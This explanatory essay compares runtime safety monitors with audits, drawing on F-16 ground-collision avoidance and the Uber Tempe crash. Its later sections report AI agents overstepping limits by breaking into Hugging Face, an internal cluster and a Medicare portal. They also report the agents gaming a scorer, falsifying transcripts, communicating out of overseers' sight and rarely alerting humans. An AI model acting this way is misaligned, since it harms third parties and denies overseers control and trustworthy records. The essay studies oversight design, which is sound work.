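Designers can place a shield before or after the policy's choice. A shield placed after the choice is a gate, which checks the action and replaces it if it is bad. A shield placed before the choice gives the policy a list of safe actions. This works more like a constraint in the planner, though the list still comes from separate code that engineers can verify. Either version can also run during training, when a policy tries many bad actions. A policy that always trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid danger without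 it, so removing the shield later is risky.

Listing every state in advance works for a row of cells but is impractical for a vehicle. Musau and colleagues did the calculation while the vehicle was moving, using a one-tenth-scale racing car and several controllers, some based on machine learning. On each pass, their software calculated the car's reachable set, which is every position it could reach within a short period, given the controller's command and the uncertainty in the measurements. It did the same for any other car. If the car's reachable set overlapped an obstacle or another car's set, the safety controller took over.

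The approach treats the controller as a black box, but it still needs a model of other vehicles. Musau and colleagues assume that the other car will hold its speed and direction throughout the short forecast, which is wrong if that car brakes sharply. The following-distance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is more cautious because it allows for the possibility that the car ahead might brake as hard as it can.

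### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and ASTM International has published a standard for it, F3269-21. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues describe the standard's design in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*. A safety monitor monitors a complex function, such as a neural network that flies a drone, and switches control to a recovery function when it detects a breach of a safety property.

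The recovery function must be "assured", which in the standard means that there is enough evidence to show an acceptable level of rigour. The complex function doesn't have to meet that requirement. The standard also deals with the coverage of the monitor, of the recovery functions and of the arrangement as a whole, which together are meant to guarantee that no critical task lacks protection. A drone with a rigorous altitude monitor but nothing to keep it out of restricted airspace would have a gap in coverage.

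Schirmer and colleagues note that aviation standards describe what a monitor must achieve and leave open how to build one. They recommend writing the rules in a formal language and generating the monitor's code from them, because handwritten monitors become hard to check as rules get more complicated. One of their examples is a rule that an aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of receiving a takeoff command:

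$$\square\big((cmd = takeoff) \rightarrow \lozenge_{[0,40]}(alt \ge 600)\big)$$

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some point within the next 40 seconds".

Goodloe gives a fuller example of verifying the check itself. NASA researchers wanted to monitor software that plans its own flight paths and behaves too unpredictably for conventional approval. The rule is that two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. Other NASA researchers had already found a formula that tests whether a planned manoeuvre achieves this:

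$$\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{v} \ \ge\ \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{s}-D^2}}{D}\,\det(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{v}) \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon\det(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{v}) \le 0$$

$\mathbf{s}$ is the position of one aircraft relative to the other, $\mathbf{v}$ is its relative velocity after the manoeuvre, $D$ is the required separation, and $\varepsilon$ is 1 or −1 depending on the side on which they pass. If $D$ is 5 nautical miles and the aircraft are 10 nautical miles apart and closing, the formula requires the relative course to point at least 30 degrees away from the line between them. At exactly 30 degrees, they pass 5 nautical miles apart.

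The planning software may search a vast number of paths, but the monitor only has to evaluate this formula on the path the software chooses. The researchers wrote the formula in Copilot, a language for monitors whose programs always run in fixed time and memory. They then used automated tools to prove properties of the formula, such as that it gives the same answer from either aircraft's point of view. Verifying even this small check took a good deal of skilled work, and a human expert had to guide the tools through some of the deeper proofs.

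NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration have also sought industry research on whether run-time assurance could be an alternative to the usual approval process. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a design for an electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Highly automated software flies until the aircraft is about to break a safety requirement, and then less automated software takes over. The aircraft was hypothetical, so the study compares engineering practices and has no flight data.

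### Automatic ground collision avoidance

A flight record exists for the F-16 fighter. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a tight turn, lost their sense of which way is up or become fixated on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses to such crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) gives the same share of deaths in a 2021 release but attributes roughly half of all F-16 losses to ground collisions.

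The Air Force first tried warnings. Amy Burns, who managed AFRL's collision-avoidance programme, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different manual warning systems and that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. She gave two reasons. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and conscious pilots often found that the warnings came too early, so they ignored them or switched the systems off. Burns was describing her own programme's predecessors, and a flat accident rate over many years can have other causes, but both reasons would apply to any warning in that cockpit.

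The replacement, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), takes control. According to Burns, it works in this way:

1. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain.
2. In flight, the system finds the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation, scans the map ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points.
3. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began.
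4. If that recovery path is going to hit the profile, the system takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

This is the Simplex switching rule, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The system tests the recovery path as well as the aircraft's current path, so it allows a steep dive towards a hillside as long as a pull-up would clear the hill. AFRL based the system on time to impact instead of altitude because, in a fast, steep dive, a recovery that starts at a preset height may come too late.

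Pilots keep some control throughout. Before it acts, the system shows converging arrows on the head-up display and sounds a warning. The pilot can disable it, and a conscious pilot can also pull harder than the system does. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 g and levelled out much higher than the automatic recovery alone would have.

The override made nuisance activations a serious danger. If the system often took over from pilots who were flying low on purpose, they would turn it off, as they had with the warnings. Burns's team had pilots fly at the ground from many angles and found that they did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team therefore designed Auto GCAS to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too late for a pilot to recover unaided but early enough for the computer. The system almost never needs to interrupt a pilot who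 is in control, because such a pilot will already have pulled up.

Few other machines have such a useful gap between the last moment when a competent operator would act and the last moment when a computer still can. This gap helps explain how one design could avoid both misses and false alarms, even though widening a safety margin normally reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Air Combat Command reports that AFRL's tests, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries with no failures. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they support a failure rate below about one in 560 with 95% confidence. The testers needed only 103 flights to gather this evidence because they could create the emergency on demand. AFRL also describes a later test, in June 2019, in which a pilot flew an F-35 at low level through West Virginia to confirm that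 the system gave no false collision warnings.

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. Within four months, it had saved two pilots, while two others died in F-16 crashes of the kind it was meant to prevent. One of the survivors, who knew both of the dead pilots, wrote that the system might have saved them too. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* recounts a later case in which a student pilot blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre and could not have responded to a warning while unconscious. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up as he came round, and he then added to the pull.

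Sources differ on how many saves the system has made. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the highest official figure, crediting the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. AFRL's 2021 release gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and the head of its Israeli subsidiary repeated those numbers in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. A speaker quoted in The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) mentioned documented cases of 15 people who are alive because of the system.

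Counting a save requires some judgment about what the pilot would have done without the system, but that judgment is easy when an unconscious pilot is heading for the ground. AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Even the lower count of saves is strong evidence against the claim that an outside check cannot act in time to prevent a fatal error. It is weaker evidence about autonomous systems, because the controller that failed in these cases was human.

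### Ranking the controls

A hierarchy of risk controls from the University of York ranks assured external controls first. Its authors have doubts about their own ranking.

The 12-metre robot illustrates the case for putting these controls at the top. Engineers can prove that the monitor and brakes work without knowing anything about the controller, and they don't have to repeat the proof each time someone retrains the controller.

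Still, any fixed ranking of controls deserves caution. Chemical engineers would first ask whether the robot needs to travel at 10 m/s. The quality of a control also matters more than its type. A fully assured collision monitor won't stop a robot from delivering the wrong medicine, but a modest internal check on the label might. The word "assured" also excludes many of the external controls that people use. Nav2's Collision Monitor, for example, would not qualify just because it is separate, since it has no hard real-time safety certification.

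### Conditions for an effective check

An outside check can only guard against a hazard it can observe. Auto GCAS has an unusually easy one to observe, because the ground is fixed and mapped. Goodloe contrasts rules such as "do not hit a pedestrian" with more precise ones, such as keeping 5 metres from any object in the vehicle's path. A monitor can enforce the precise rule, but that rule may not be what the safety expert meant. For some hazards, such as a wrong guess about which old reports matter to a user, a monitor may have nothing to measure.

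A run-time check also needs a safe state that the backup controller can reach. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and an insulin pump that shuts down prevents an overdose but leaves the patient without insulin. Damage can also eliminate a safe state. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby describes Simplex as a guardrail, with a certified controller keeping an untrusted one within limits. For a damaged aircraft, he removes the guardrail and concludes that engineers seem to need to verify the adaptive controller after all.

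A recovery from one hazard can also create another. The pull-up that saves an F-16 from the ground could bring it into the path of another aircraft. AFRL therefore built a companion system, with nine recovery manoeuvres, to prevent mid-air collisions, and then had to make sure it would not steer a jet into the ground. More generally, Goodloe warns that when several monitors detect trouble at once, each may trigger its own response, and engineers have to verify that the responses are safe in combination.

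The last condition is independence. Goodloe's group runs monitors on the same computer as the software they watch, but in separate partitions with their own memory and processing time, so that a crash in one doesn't spread to the other. Auto GCAS is less separate than its record might suggest. On the first F-16s to receive it, Auto GCAS is a software update to the flight control computer and other avionics, and it uses the aircraft's own navigation data. This works well because the controller it monitors is the pilot, and a pilot's blackout doesn't affect the computer. If the controller were another program on that computer, one hardware fault could stop both.

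## The case for auditing after the fact

The F-16's manual warning systems all operated in flight, but none could show that they were failing to save pilots. Engineers could see that only in the accident rate, which takes years of fleet-wide records to calculate.

Auditors can spend months on the records of every machine, including what happened after each action, whereas a runtime monitor has perhaps a tenth of a second to judge the readings of one machine. Auditors can also look for causes of unsafe actions that nobody has written a rule for, and if they find one in the software, the developer can remove it from every copy. A monitor that blocks an unsafe action leaves the cause in place, so the machine may try the same action again a minute later.

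The drawback is that the action under examination has already happened. The case for audits therefore rests on the later failures they prevent.

### Investigations, log reviews and behavioural audits

Incident investigators start from a known failure and work backwards. They need to know what the system sensed, inferred and commanded, and when, along with the software version and settings. In the warehouse aisle, a log of motor commands would show only that the robot never braked. To learn that the software had classified the worker as part of a rack, investigators would need the stored scan and its label. The US inquiry into the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, was this kind of investigation.

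For an AI agent, the main record is the transcript, which contains its instructions, its commands, the replies it received and the reasoning it wrote out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the questions that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has proposed for independent investigators. The investigators would ask which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents tried to deceive people. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

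A routine log review starts without a known failure, so reviewers search the records of ordinary operation for breaches and patterns. They also need records of uneventful runs, in the same format from every machine, to calculate how often a problem occurs. Ten fast passes around a blind corner are alarming in 100 trips but may be a minor problem in 100,000.

A behavioural audit examines the system itself instead of its history. Auditors put the system in prepared situations and count what it does, as Li and colleagues did with their 55 tasks. They don't need an accident to study, but they do need the exact version of the system and its real configuration. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test OpenAI built to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding computer systems during a security exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when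 the model ran with the instructions and control software of the public ChatGPT product. An auditor who tested only the product could badly underestimate the risk from the same model in the laboratory.

### A fleet of 1,000 machines

Suppose 1,000 identical machines each fail once in 10,000 hours on average, all because of the same software fault. A single machine would run for more than a year between failures, and its owner might blame a failure on bad luck. The whole fleet would average one failure every 10 hours, or about 50 in three weeks of continuous running. If auditors then identify the fault and an update removes it, it will cause no more failures.

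Now suppose the fleet has no audit but has a monitor that stops 90% of these failures from the start, so one gets through every 100 hours. At 500 hours, it has had only 5 failures, far fewer than the audited fleet. But the fault is still there, so the total reaches 50 at 5,000 hours, or about seven months, and 100 at 10,000 hours.

If an audit removes the fault after $T$ hours and a monitor stops a fraction $c$ of failures, the two totals are equal at:

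$$t = \frac{T}{1-c} = \frac{500}{1-0.9} = 5{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

Fleet size and failure rate cancel out, but the monitor's quality matters a great deal. A monitor that stops 99% of failures stays ahead of auditing for 50,000 hours, or nearly six years.

The result also depends on the repair being nearly complete. If the update removes only 80% of the failures, the fleet still has one every 50 hours, twice the rate with the monitor, and the audit never catches up. If it removes 95%, the audit catches up at 9,500 hours.

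An operator can use both a monitor and audits. In that case, 5 failures get through in the first 500 hours and the monitor logs the other 45, so the auditors still have 50 cases to study. After a complete repair, the total number of failures that get through stays at 5.

Adding up failures in this way makes sense for damaged pallets or mistaken refunds, but not when a single failure could kill hundreds of people. A fleet without a monitor has its first failure after about 10 hours, and an excellent audit at 500 hours cannot undo it. The 90% monitor only delays the first failure to about 100 hours. An unguarded fleet would have 500 failures in 5,000 hours, so to have a 99% chance of preventing them all, a monitor could miss no more than about one in 50,000. For hazards like this, auditors have to learn from near misses and from tests before release, and designers have a strong reason to remove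 the hazard altogether.

### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to be isolated from the internet and from one another.

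The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed it first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the language model that sorts the company's security alerts flagged the attack. Staff then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the intruder's movements in hours, which would usually take days. They concluded that an autonomous system had carried out the attack but did not know which model was behind it.

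The two companies had to compare records to identify the source. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate unusual activity inside its research network. Nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

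Identifying the source had therefore taken nine days from the start of the intrusion, and the agents had not stopped in the meantime. OpenAI reports that between 13 and 19 July the agents turned to the company's internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

### The agents' reasons

Two reports followed on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The second, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The three investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

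Hugging Face's logs recorded what the intruder did. The agents' transcripts also contained their written reasoning, which gave the investigators evidence of why they did it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out how to produce the right answer by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

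Wijk and colleagues used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The AI labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as searching for solutions or earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. But it also says that most of the agents already had the correct answer and kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. They were wrong. OpenAI's internal version did not check how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

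Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which did so.

Probably no one would have written a rule for this chain of events in advance. OpenAI's review of its training and test records found four patterns behind it: cheating to earn reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on goals from one another. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A gate could have blocked a forbidden connection, but it would not have shown that more than a fifth of the tasks gave agents a reason to seek one.

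OpenAI also did more than block individual actions. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models behind most of the attack, and had locked away their weights, the stored numbers that make up a model. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. A developer can remove a fault from every copy only if it knows where all the copies are. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

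Old records can also help developers design new monitors. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning as the model worked, but had not run them on these tests. It now says the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI used what it knew about the incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective review. If the current version includes those improvements, it should do well on this incident. Its performance on a different kind of attack is harder to predict.

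### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI had earlier opportunities to find these causes. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service.

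They removed that access and blocked the known weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to the internet and set up a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response had not understood how significant the agents' communications were. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on them.

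These events weaken any simple case for audits. OpenAI had the records and people were looking at them, but the early July investigation led to repairs of particular weaknesses, and the agents still had their reasons for seeking a way out. Similarly, the failures in the fleet example continue after the update because the repair is partial. A broader investigation might have prevented the intrusion, but only if someone had had the authority to keep the tests on hold until it finished.

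### The June access to an Australian Medicare portal

A log review uncovered the second case. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that government systems had not detected the access and that an investigation would examine why. The portal held aggregate statistics, not patients' medical histories, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

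Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach, using emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review covering billions of training and test runs. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the company launched the review partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion.

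OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after it first recorded the incident. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

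OpenAI did not begin this log review until after the Hugging Face intrusion, so the first 54 days are weak evidence of how quickly such a review can work. A weekly search of the same records might have found the access in June, if the reviewers had known what to look for. Better auditing would not have shortened the 29-day wait that followed, because OpenAI already had the finding. Earlier notification would have required OpenAI to decide to report it, or a rule compelling it to do so. Information Age writes that the case has given the Australian government more reason to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

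The review was slow, but it uncovered an intrusion that Australia's own systems had missed. It also shows how one investigation can lead to another. Without the inquiry into Hugging Face, OpenAI might have overlooked the Medicare records for much longer.

### Whether audits come too late

Fatmi (2026) proposes a gate for AI agents in *Faramesh* and objects that logging systems record what an action did but cannot prevent it. This objection is correct for the action under review if that action is irreversible.

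An audit can take place after an action but before its commit point, while people can still undo the action. A weekly log review can find a wrongful deletion while the file is still in the recycle bin. If a bank can recall a payment for two days, a nightly review could find a wrongful payment in time. Operators can therefore make audits more useful by giving people longer to undo actions, as well as by reviewing the logs more often.

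People can also use an audit's findings to improve later controls. After its investigation, OpenAI began requiring live monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at or above a certain capability use tools in reinforcement-learning training or evaluations. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the activity. The investigation helped OpenAI decide which behaviour these runtime measures should look for and see where monitoring had been missing.

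### Whether auditors can trust the records

Auditors may also see only what the developer gives them. Wijk and colleagues describe the limits of the METR and Redwood investigation at length. They could enter OpenAI's offices only because the company agreed. OpenAI set the period under review, which left out the earlier message boards in May and the attack on its own systems after 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment from the company.

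They could not run a behavioural audit of the main model either. OpenAI told them the model was no longer available, even to its own researchers. Removing access to the model made it safer but left outsiders with only its past behaviour to study.

The choice of records mattered. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators later received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and they greatly expanded and revised their report during their visits. To test how complete the larger set was, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They estimated from this that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Auditors can apply the same test whenever they have two records of the same events.

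Agents had falsified commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. Anyone relying on the transcripts would want to know whether they are separate, because an agent that can rewrite its own log can mislead an audit as well as a scorer.

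The volume of data was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no case of deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have detected one.

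The best protection is a second set of records that the developer does not control. Hugging Face had its own logs, so it could describe the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved, and the two companies could later check their evidence against each other's. Australia first learned of the access to its portal from OpenAI's email, although its investigators could then examine the server.

Outside auditors may depend on AI developers for tools as well as records. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on their own computers. The company now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

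## Whether an outside check can act in time

Audits can prevent later failures, but the argument against outside checks is about the failure in progress. Its third premise is that by the time a check has an output or a record to examine, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Engineers can test this by measuring how long the check takes and how much time there is before the harm occurs.

### The timing condition

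A check has to detect the danger, decide what to do, and get the brakes, valve or software to respond. It acts in time if

$$t_{detect} + t_{decide} + t_{act} < t_{commit}$$

where $t_{commit}$ is the time between the danger becoming detectable and the commit point. For a vehicle, the commit point here is the last moment when the brakes can take hold and still prevent the collision. The warehouse robot needs 1 m to brake from 2 metres per second. (The 1.4 m given earlier also included its reaction time.) If its scanner first picks up a worker 3 m away, the robot has 2 m, or one second, for all three steps.

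A check can meet this condition whether it is inside or outside the planner, as long as it is fast enough.

Car makers already work to a similar limit. ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, defines a "fault tolerant time interval" as the shortest time between a fault and the hazardous event it could cause. In a safety manual for one of its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments explains that the chip must detect a fault and enter a safe state within this interval, so designers have to run its checks often enough. The interval can be hard to determine because, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgment to decide when the hazardous event begins.

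A monitor that samples its surroundings at intervals may also need more than one cycle to judge the risk correctly. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) analyzes this for a car that must keep the following distance set by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In the safest of three states, the monitor can misjudge the risk two cycles in a row without the car breaking the rule. In the middle state it can be wrong once, and in the riskiest state it must be right every time. Shorter cycles let the monitor react sooner but leave less time to calculate the risk.

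*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots whose models turn images and instructions into movement, warns that a collision may happen in the time a check takes to diagnose the problem. One method in the survey compares the robot's movements with successful demonstrations and can raise a warning in under 100 milliseconds. In that time, a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers up to 20 cm, and a car at 20 metres per second up to 2 m.

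Deadlines also vary with conditions. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, 2022) illustrates this with braking on a snowy road. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends giving every monitored condition its own response deadline.

### Two meanings of "outside"

Mavračić treats two kinds of separation as one when objecting to platforms outside the reasoning loop. A check can be outside the process that chooses the action, outside the path the action takes from that process to the motors or the network, or both.

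A check that is separate from the process choosing an action can still stop it, provided the check has access to the path that carries the action out. An emergency braking system that works independently of the driver is outside the process that chooses the speed, but it can apply the brakes directly. A dashboard in a head office is outside both the process and the path, so it can inform people but cannot stop anything itself.

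### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software, had a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the software's logs and reconstructed the final seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

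| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
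| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the pedestrian, about 350 feet (107 m) ahead. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

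Software can predict where an object is going by comparing its current position with earlier ones. Uber's software discarded the earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label, leaving only one position, which is not enough to calculate speed or direction. It then treated the pedestrian either as stationary or as a vehicle or bicycle following the next lane. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never labelled her as a pedestrian.

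The crash supports the first premise of the argument against outside checks, which is that the failure occurs when the system forms its decision. The sensors tracked the pedestrian until impact and the software reported no sensor or system failure, so a check that waited for a fault report would not have acted.

However, a check could have looked for repeated label changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists repeated replanning and rising uncertainty among the signs that a safety margin may be shrinking. A monitor could have slowed the car once an object close to its lane had changed label three times, which happened more than two seconds before impact. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule on Uber's logs, and it might have caused many false alarms.

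### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require braking at more than 7 m/s² or changing the braking rate by more than 5 m/s³. A low limit on this rate of change, called "jerk", makes braking smoother, but the brakes take longer to reach full force.

When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the pause began.

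If the danger remained after one second, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually. It was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

The pause made hard braking less likely. A car approaching a fixed obstacle needs to brake harder the longer it waits. If stopping already required more than 7 m/s² at the start of the pause, it would require even more a second later, so the software could brake hard only if the situation had improved, for example because the pedestrian had moved out of the way.

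### Braking from 1.2 seconds

The logged speeds make it possible to estimate what earlier braking would have done. The following figures are calculations, not NTSB findings. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and it covered about 22.3 m before it hit the pedestrian. If it had immediately braked at the software's limit of 7 m/s², its speed at the same point would have been:

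$$v = \sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22.3} \approx 7.8 \text{ m/s}$$

The car would have reached the pedestrian at between 17 and 18 mph instead of 39, with about a fifth of the energy. It would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, giving the pedestrian slightly more time to move clear.

This estimate assumes that the brakes reach 7 m/s² instantly. The next table shows how much the jerk limit matters. The figures still leave out any delay before the brakes respond. The rows with a jerk limit also leave out the gentle slowing already under way for a planned turn, so their impact speeds are slightly too high.

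| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Calculated speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| Up to 7 m/s², with Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 17 to 18 mph |
| 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) immediately | Stops about 1.6 m short |

The last row uses the average braking rate that the Tempe police found the car could achieve on that road. At that rate, the car would have stopped only just in time. If the brakes had taken a tenth of a second to respond, it would still have hit the pedestrian, though at only about 5 or 6 mph.

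The commit point therefore depended on who or what was applying the brakes. It came about 2.2 seconds before impact with both of the software's limits in force, but about 1.1 seconds before impact if full braking was available at once. A control outside the planner that could use the full brakes would have had roughly a second longer to act than the planner did. Auto GCAS has a similar advantage because it can recover an F-16 later than a pilot could.

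The software had about 3.4 seconds between the first detection and the earlier of these commit points but did not detect in that time that the pedestrian was crossing, so time was not the main problem inside the software either.

### Volvo's emergency braking

The XC90 came with Volvo's collision-avoidance system, which could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists. It was inactive because Uber had set up the car so that engaging Uber's software switched Volvo's system off. According to both companies, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

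Volvo later simulated how its system would have handled the crash, using 20 variations in the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, slowing the car gave her time to walk past the point where their paths crossed.

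These results call for some caution because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car's speed was also at the edge of the system's stated range, which ended at 43 mph for pedestrians and cyclists. The NTSB says the system could cut the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian. From 43 mph, that would leave at least 15 mph, which is hard to reconcile with impacts below 10 mph.

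A physical test supports the general finding, though. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, driving the same year and model of Volvo at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

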